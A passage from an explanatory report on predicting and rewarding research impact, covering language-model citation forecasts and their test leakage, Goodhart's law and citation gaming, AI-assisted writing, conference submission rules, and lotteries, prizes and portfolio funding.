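where θ is the angle between the topic's direction of movement and a line from the topic's centre to the paper.

Suppose a topic is moving due east in two dimensions. A paper three steps east and one step north of the centre scores 0.95, a paper due north scores 0, and a paper due west scores −1. Distance makes no difference, so a paper slightly to the east scores as high as one far to the east. This method should work well for papers that arrive slightly before a trend. But a paper that takes the topic in a new direction will score low, even if researchers later follow it.

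### Why both results can be right

The 83% accuracy and the 0.5 correlation can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Tong and colleagues tested their models on pairs of papers with large differences. In the main test, the two papers' citation counts had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. Ding and colleagues ranked every paper, including the many with similar outcomes.

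The next table shows how choosing such pairs affects how often a forecast would put two papers in the right order, assuming forecasts and outcomes both follow normal distributions.

| Correlation between forecast and outcome | Random pair | Outcomes two standard deviations apart | Outcomes three standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58% | 64% | 71% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 79% | 89% |

A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 could therefore score around 80% on widely separated pairs. But a correlation of 0.25 would be too low to reach that score, so the choice of pairs can't fully explain why language models did well in one study and badly in the other.

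Several other differences probably contributed. GitHub stars and online attention depend on things an abstract may not reveal, such as whether the authors released good software. Ding and colleagues also drew their papers from three narrow areas, where a model gains less from knowing which subjects are popular. They asked the general models to rate papers from 1 to 10 for novelty, interest and potential impact, which may be harder than choosing the better of two. The newest papers in their sample had been out for less than a year, so luck strongly influenced the outcomes.

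Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves many errors in picking out the most important papers. Under the same assumptions, about 32% of the papers forecast to be in the top tenth would end up there. For the top 1%, the figure would be only about 13%. That is 13 times the rate expected by chance and could help an editor decide what to read first, but a funder who backed only those papers would miss most of the eventual leaders.

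### How the answer can leak into the test

A system is forecasting only if it has no information about what happened later. Researchers who test forecasts on old papers can accidentally break this rule in at least two ways.

The training text of a recent language model includes thousands of papers, articles and forum posts that mention famous earlier papers. If a test asks the model to judge the abstract of a celebrated 2017 paper, its answer may draw on text written after the paper became famous. High accuracy on old papers can therefore be partly due to memorization.

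Tong and colleagues checked whether memory explained their results by using papers that appeared after the release of the models they had trained. On 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, their best model was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.6% before training. The data used to build it couldn't have covered these papers, so memory does not explain most of its success.

The second kind of leak comes from the outcomes used in training. Suppose a researcher in 2026 wants to know how well a system could have predicted the success of papers from July 2024. Even if the system learns only from papers published before that month, labeling those papers with their 2026 citation counts gives it two years of later information. The system could then learn where the field went next from, for example, a May 2024 paper with hundreds of citations.

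Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they trained FAME on final impact figures that a real forecaster wouldn't have had. They tried to make the comparison fair by giving language models the same kind of information, but they gave each one only 30 labelled examples, while FAME learned from the whole set of earlier papers. FAME's correlation of about 0.5 and its lead over the language models may therefore both be too high.

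Tong and colleagues' training labels could cause a milder version of this problem. They seem to have collected the citation counts in December 2025, so the labels would reflect which subjects were popular in the same year that the 2025 test papers came out. The pairs from September to December are much less exposed to this, so the 81.4% result on those pairs is the most convincing in the study.

The safest test would be to save a model's forecasts for new papers with a public timestamp, then wait for the outcomes. This would avoid both leaks, but it would bring back the delay that the models were supposed to remove.

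### A faster way to predict attention

A forecast with no leaks is still limited by the outcome it predicts. Tong and colleagues define impact as the citations a paper will eventually receive, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers on 22 July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. Counts that early predict long-term totals poorly. In computer science and physics, the two papers in each pair also had to differ by at least 32 citations, so every pair included a paper that had been cited unusually quickly.

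A test based on short-term citations can't count a paper with delayed recognition as the right answer. Highly novel papers tend to receive fewer citations at first, so a model that correctly predicted their long-term importance would often be marked wrong. Training on short-term counts also makes the model favour papers that are cited sooner. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

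A model trained on citations can also learn to score papers higher for how they present their work. A study of 106,000 papers, described in the University of Illinois' *Novelty claims in research shape scientific authority* (2026), found that authors who claim novelty receive more citations, and that differences in how often men and women make such claims help explain the gender gap in citations. A model trained only to predict citations is therefore likely to use phrases that claim novelty. Removing those phrases from its input might make its forecasts fairer, though less accurate.

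In fields such as psychology and economics, citation counts barely differ between sound and unsound findings, so a model trained on them is unlikely to learn to tell the two apart. Tong and colleagues' models also use only a paper's title and abstract, which rarely contain enough detail to reveal a faulty method. Even a perfect forecast of citations can favor unsound work. In 1969, it would have ranked papers on polywater very highly, although polywater turned out to be ordinary water containing impurities.

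These faults can spread when researchers use a forecast to guide other systems. Tong and colleagues used one of their citation models to train a second model that proposes research ideas. When three other language models were asked which ideas would be cited more, they picked the trained model's ideas over its untrained version's about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si and colleagues found that an idea that sounds promising can look much worse once someone has tried it.

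Researchers could reduce the bias against papers that gain citations slowly by training models on citations collected over ten years or more, which are better evidence of lasting influence. But in 2026 such a model could learn only from papers published by 2016, before many of today's research topics existed, so it would have less information about the new work it was scoring.

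## What happens when an indicator is used to reward research?

Rewarding researchers for an indicator gives them a reason to raise it without doing better work, so the indicator can become less informative. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Traag adds that an indicator may have been valid until people began to act on it.

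### How a reward weakens the link with quality

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists three mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. Selecting people by score leads to disappointment even when everyone is honest, because high scores partly reflect luck. If quality and luck contribute equally to a score, people who score two points above average are typically only one point above average in quality. Causal intervention means changing the indicator without changing quality, as when a department notices that good papers have long reference lists and tells its staff to add references. Adversarial behaviour is deliberate gaming of the indicator.

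A simple model shows when gaming does the most damage:

score = quality + luck + gaming

In this invented example, quality and luck each have a variance of 1. In the last two rows, gaming has a variance of 2.

| Gaming | Correlation between score and quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Everyone gains the same amount | 0.71 |
| Some gain more than others, regardless of quality | 0.50 |
| Weaker researchers tend to gain more | 0.29 |

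If all researchers game an indicator equally, their scores rise but their ranking stays the same. Gaming distorts the ranking when some researchers do it more than others, and the distortion is worst when those with the weakest work do it most.

Early indicators are often easier to fake because an author controls them alone. Anyone can rewrite an abstract or claim novelty in an afternoon, but raising a ten-year citation count usually takes help from other people. An early reward also arrives before anyone has had time to check the work. However, some early indicators, such as computer-checked proofs, are very hard to fake, and some late ones, including citation counts, are fairly easy to inflate.

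### Citations as a target

Italy is the best-documented national case. A 2010 reform required academics to obtain a national qualification before applying for a post or promotion. In the sciences, candidates had to pass a threshold on at least two of three indicators: journal articles, citations and the h-index. The h-index is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Candidates' citations of their own work counted.

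The h-index can be very easy to raise. Suppose a researcher's six papers have 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 4 citations. The h-index is 4, because only four papers have five or more. One self-citation to the fifth paper raises the h-index to 5, which could be enough to pass a threshold.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a national effect. For 11 countries, they calculated what share of the citations to each country's papers came from papers with an author in the same country. This share includes self-citations and citations within "citation clubs", whose members agree to cite each other.

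Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's share rose about as fast as other countries' shares. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3.6 in the other ten countries. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields. The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the new rules. This still fits the explanation, because researchers who change their habits in 2011 add citations to papers published in earlier years.

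More international collaboration would also raise the share, but Baccini and colleagues found no unusual increase in collaboration in Italy. They could not rule out that Italian researchers had moved to narrower topics of mainly national interest, though this would have had to happen across most fields at the same time, and only in Italy. They also describe more direct evidence from Marco Seeber and colleagues, who found that scientists in four Italian research areas significantly increased their self-citations if they needed to meet the thresholds.

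*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputes that self-citations rose and credits the evaluations with raising the impact of Italian research. Both effects could occur together, since a reward can encourage harder work as well as gaming. National citation shares can't show whether weaker candidates got jobs as a result.

Citation rankings are especially easy to manipulate in small fields. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025) explains that mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so a few people trading citations can distort the rankings. In 2023 Clarivate, the company that owns Web of Science, dropped mathematics from its annual list of highly cited researchers because it considered the field more vulnerable to manipulation, according to *Screening articles by citation reputation* (2025).

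Citations can also be bought. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), researchers created a profile for a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations from a company. They also surveyed academics at leading universities. Most considered citation counts when evaluating scientists, and Google Scholar was their most common source for those counts.

Rewards can distort research without any cheating. *Metrics Over Merit* (2025) argues that citation scores don't distinguish work that nobody has cited yet from work that is not worth citing, so researchers learn to avoid topics that are slow to gain recognition. This effect is argued rather than measured, but it could do more harm than self-citation because analysts can subtract self-citations later but can't recover studies that researchers chose not to do.

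### The h-index and scientific awards

An indicator can also lose its meaning because research practices change. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, studied 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields. For each year, they ranked the researchers by h-index and by number of major awards. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of researchers in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders.

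In physics, the correlation stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average across the four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. Highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, and every author gets full credit for a paper's citations. Large physics experiments list thousands of people as authors under their own rules, so a long author list need not be a sign of gaming. Giant teams cannot fully explain the decline, which remained after the researchers excluded people who averaged more than 100 co-authors. They did not examine self-citation, so the study cannot show how much gaming contributed.

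Dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the h-index largely solved the problem in their data. This version, h-frac, had an average correlation with awards of 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. But hardly anyone was rewarding h-frac during those years. If universities used it for promotions, researchers would gain by leaving junior colleagues off their papers.

### Polished writing after language models

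Good writing used to be a rough early sign of good research because it took effort. Suppose a researcher will spend up to 60 hours writing a paper to get it published. Someone who understands the subject needs 40 hours to write it up well, and someone who doesn't needs 100. Only the first will do it, so the writing helps an editor tell them apart. If a language model cuts both times to two hours, both will submit well-written papers, and the editor can no longer use the writing to distinguish them.

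*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such a change in 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science) between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI assistance, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with the originals, and looked for the same patterns in newer abstracts.

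The researchers measured the complexity of the writing with a standard readability formula, which treats longer sentences and words as harder to read. Complexity is only one part of polish, and complex writing is not necessarily clear. As a proxy for quality, they recorded whether a journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. This reversal appeared in all three collections and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It also appeared when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity.

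If AI had only made writing uninformative, the relationship should have disappeared, not reversed. Perhaps authors with weaker results relied more heavily on AI, which would resemble the last row of the gaming table. Reviewers may also have disliked text that sounded machine-written. The study can't separate these explanations, because researchers chose whether to use AI. It measures how reviewers and editors received the papers, not whether the results were true. The detection method also misses authors who heavily edited the AI's text, and newer models may write differently.

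After authors started using AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN compared with similar authors who didn't use it. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains, up to 89%, among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. Polished English had partly reflected an author's native language, so losing it as a signal removes an unfair advantage as well as some information. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that busy editors may now rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would make it harder for unknown researchers to have their work considered.

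### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to make submission more costly for people who don't understand their own papers. Its organisers say in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The 2027 conference has four main rules:

- An author may appear on no more than five submissions.
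- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but should disclose how they used them.

The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the speaker, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The conference could therefore turn away a correct and important proof. The organisers have reason to accept that risk because they also want a meeting where speakers can answer questions about their work.

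A video is harder to fake than a well-written abstract, but an author could still rehearse an AI-written script. Naming authors puts their reputations at stake, but reviewers may then favour famous ones. The five-paper limit affects only the most prolific authors. The STOC list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. The organisers call the rules experiments. The first decisions are due in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rules improve selection.

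ICLR's new submission limit shows how a rule can create a new target. For 2027, each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. ICLR admits that the limit makes qualified reviewers valuable as coauthors, which gives them an incentive to sell or trade "gift authorships" on work they didn't do.

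### Rewards that allow for delay

Evaluators can also delay some rewards until there is better evidence, or make early decisions without claiming to know which work will succeed. The simplest change is to count citations over a longer window. The next table compares how accurate this is with how much it disadvantages a researcher who has published at a steady rate and faces a promotion review after six years. The correlations come from Jian Wang's analysis of papers from 1980.

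| Citation window | Rank correlation with 31-year citations | Share of the researcher's papers old enough to count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.27 | 83% |
| 3 years | 0.75 | 50% |
| 5 years | 0.87 | 17% |
| 10 years | 0.95 | None |

A five-year window is much fairer to novel papers than a two-year one, but it would let the committee judge only the researcher's first year of work. Longer windows are therefore more practical for judging departments or senior researchers. They don't prevent gaming, since citation clubs can operate for ten years as easily as for two.

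Test-of-time awards honour papers that have proved influential, often about ten years after publication. In 2024 NeurIPS gave its award to two already famous papers out of the 414 accepted at its 2014 conference. One introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of training AI to produce realistic images, and the other a method of translating text with neural networks. An award with odds of about one in 200 and a ten-year wait is unlikely to change what a doctoral student chooses to study, though there is little evidence on whether these awards affect researchers' choices. It also comes too late to help with a first job. Judges who start from a list of highly cited papers will also miss important work that has received little attention.

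A lottery among good proposals gives applicants an answer straight away. Reviewers remove weak proposals, and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. Once a proposal is good enough to enter the draw, further exaggeration doesn't improve its chances. Applicants could still improve their odds by submitting more proposals, so a lottery may need to limit entries per applicant.

The evidence for lotteries is mostly indirect. Panels rank strong proposals poorly, but replacing their ranking with a draw would still reduce citations. If the National Institutes of Health drew at random from proposals with scores of 0 to 20 instead of funding the better half, the average funded score would worsen by about five points. At Fang and colleagues' estimate of 9.6 citations per point, each grant would produce about 48 fewer citations, roughly a sixth of the average in Li and Agha's data. New Zealand's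 Health Research Council has used a lottery for some exploratory grants since the 2010s, and 63% of applicants surveyed supported it, though their support doesn't show that it funds better work. Winning a lottery is also weaker evidence of merit than winning a ranked competition, so it may help less with the winner's next job application.

Prizes paid after the fact reward results instead of promises. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its $1 million prize in 2010, and he declined it. The institute's rules require a proof to gain general acceptance and to have been in print for at least two years. These rules make the prize hard to win with a false result, but because the money comes after the work is done, somebody else has to fund the research.

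For most researchers, a distant prize can't replace a salary. A 5% chance of winning $1 million in ten years is worth about $31,000 today at an interest rate of 5%, far less than the cost of running a laboratory. Still, prizes seem to attract people to a subject. In 2021, Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi reported that topics associated with a prize produced 40% more papers over the next five to ten years than similar topics without one. The prizes may have caused some of this growth, or the judges may have picked topics that were about to grow anyway.

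Funders who take a portfolio approach spread money across many risky projects and accept that most will fail. If each project has an independent 5% chance of success, a funder with 20 projects has a 64% chance of at least one success, and a funder with 60 has a 95% chance. These chances are lower if the projects share an assumption that turns out to be false.

The best evidence for tolerating failure comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that supports biologists for years at a time and is lenient at the first review. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on shorter government grants. The institute's investigators produced nearly twice as many papers in the most cited 1%. They also produced more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work,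 which suggests they took more risks. But the institute chose its investigators and funded them generously, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of patience, and it still used citations to measure success.

A portfolio protects the funder better than it protects the researchers. The funder with 60 projects will probably have at least one success, while a researcher with one project has a 95% chance of having none. If the next employer looks only at results, that researcher still has a strong reason to choose a safer project. A funder can reduce the researcher's risk by paying for several years, judging researchers by how well they carried out the work, and giving those it stops funding enough time and money to find another job.
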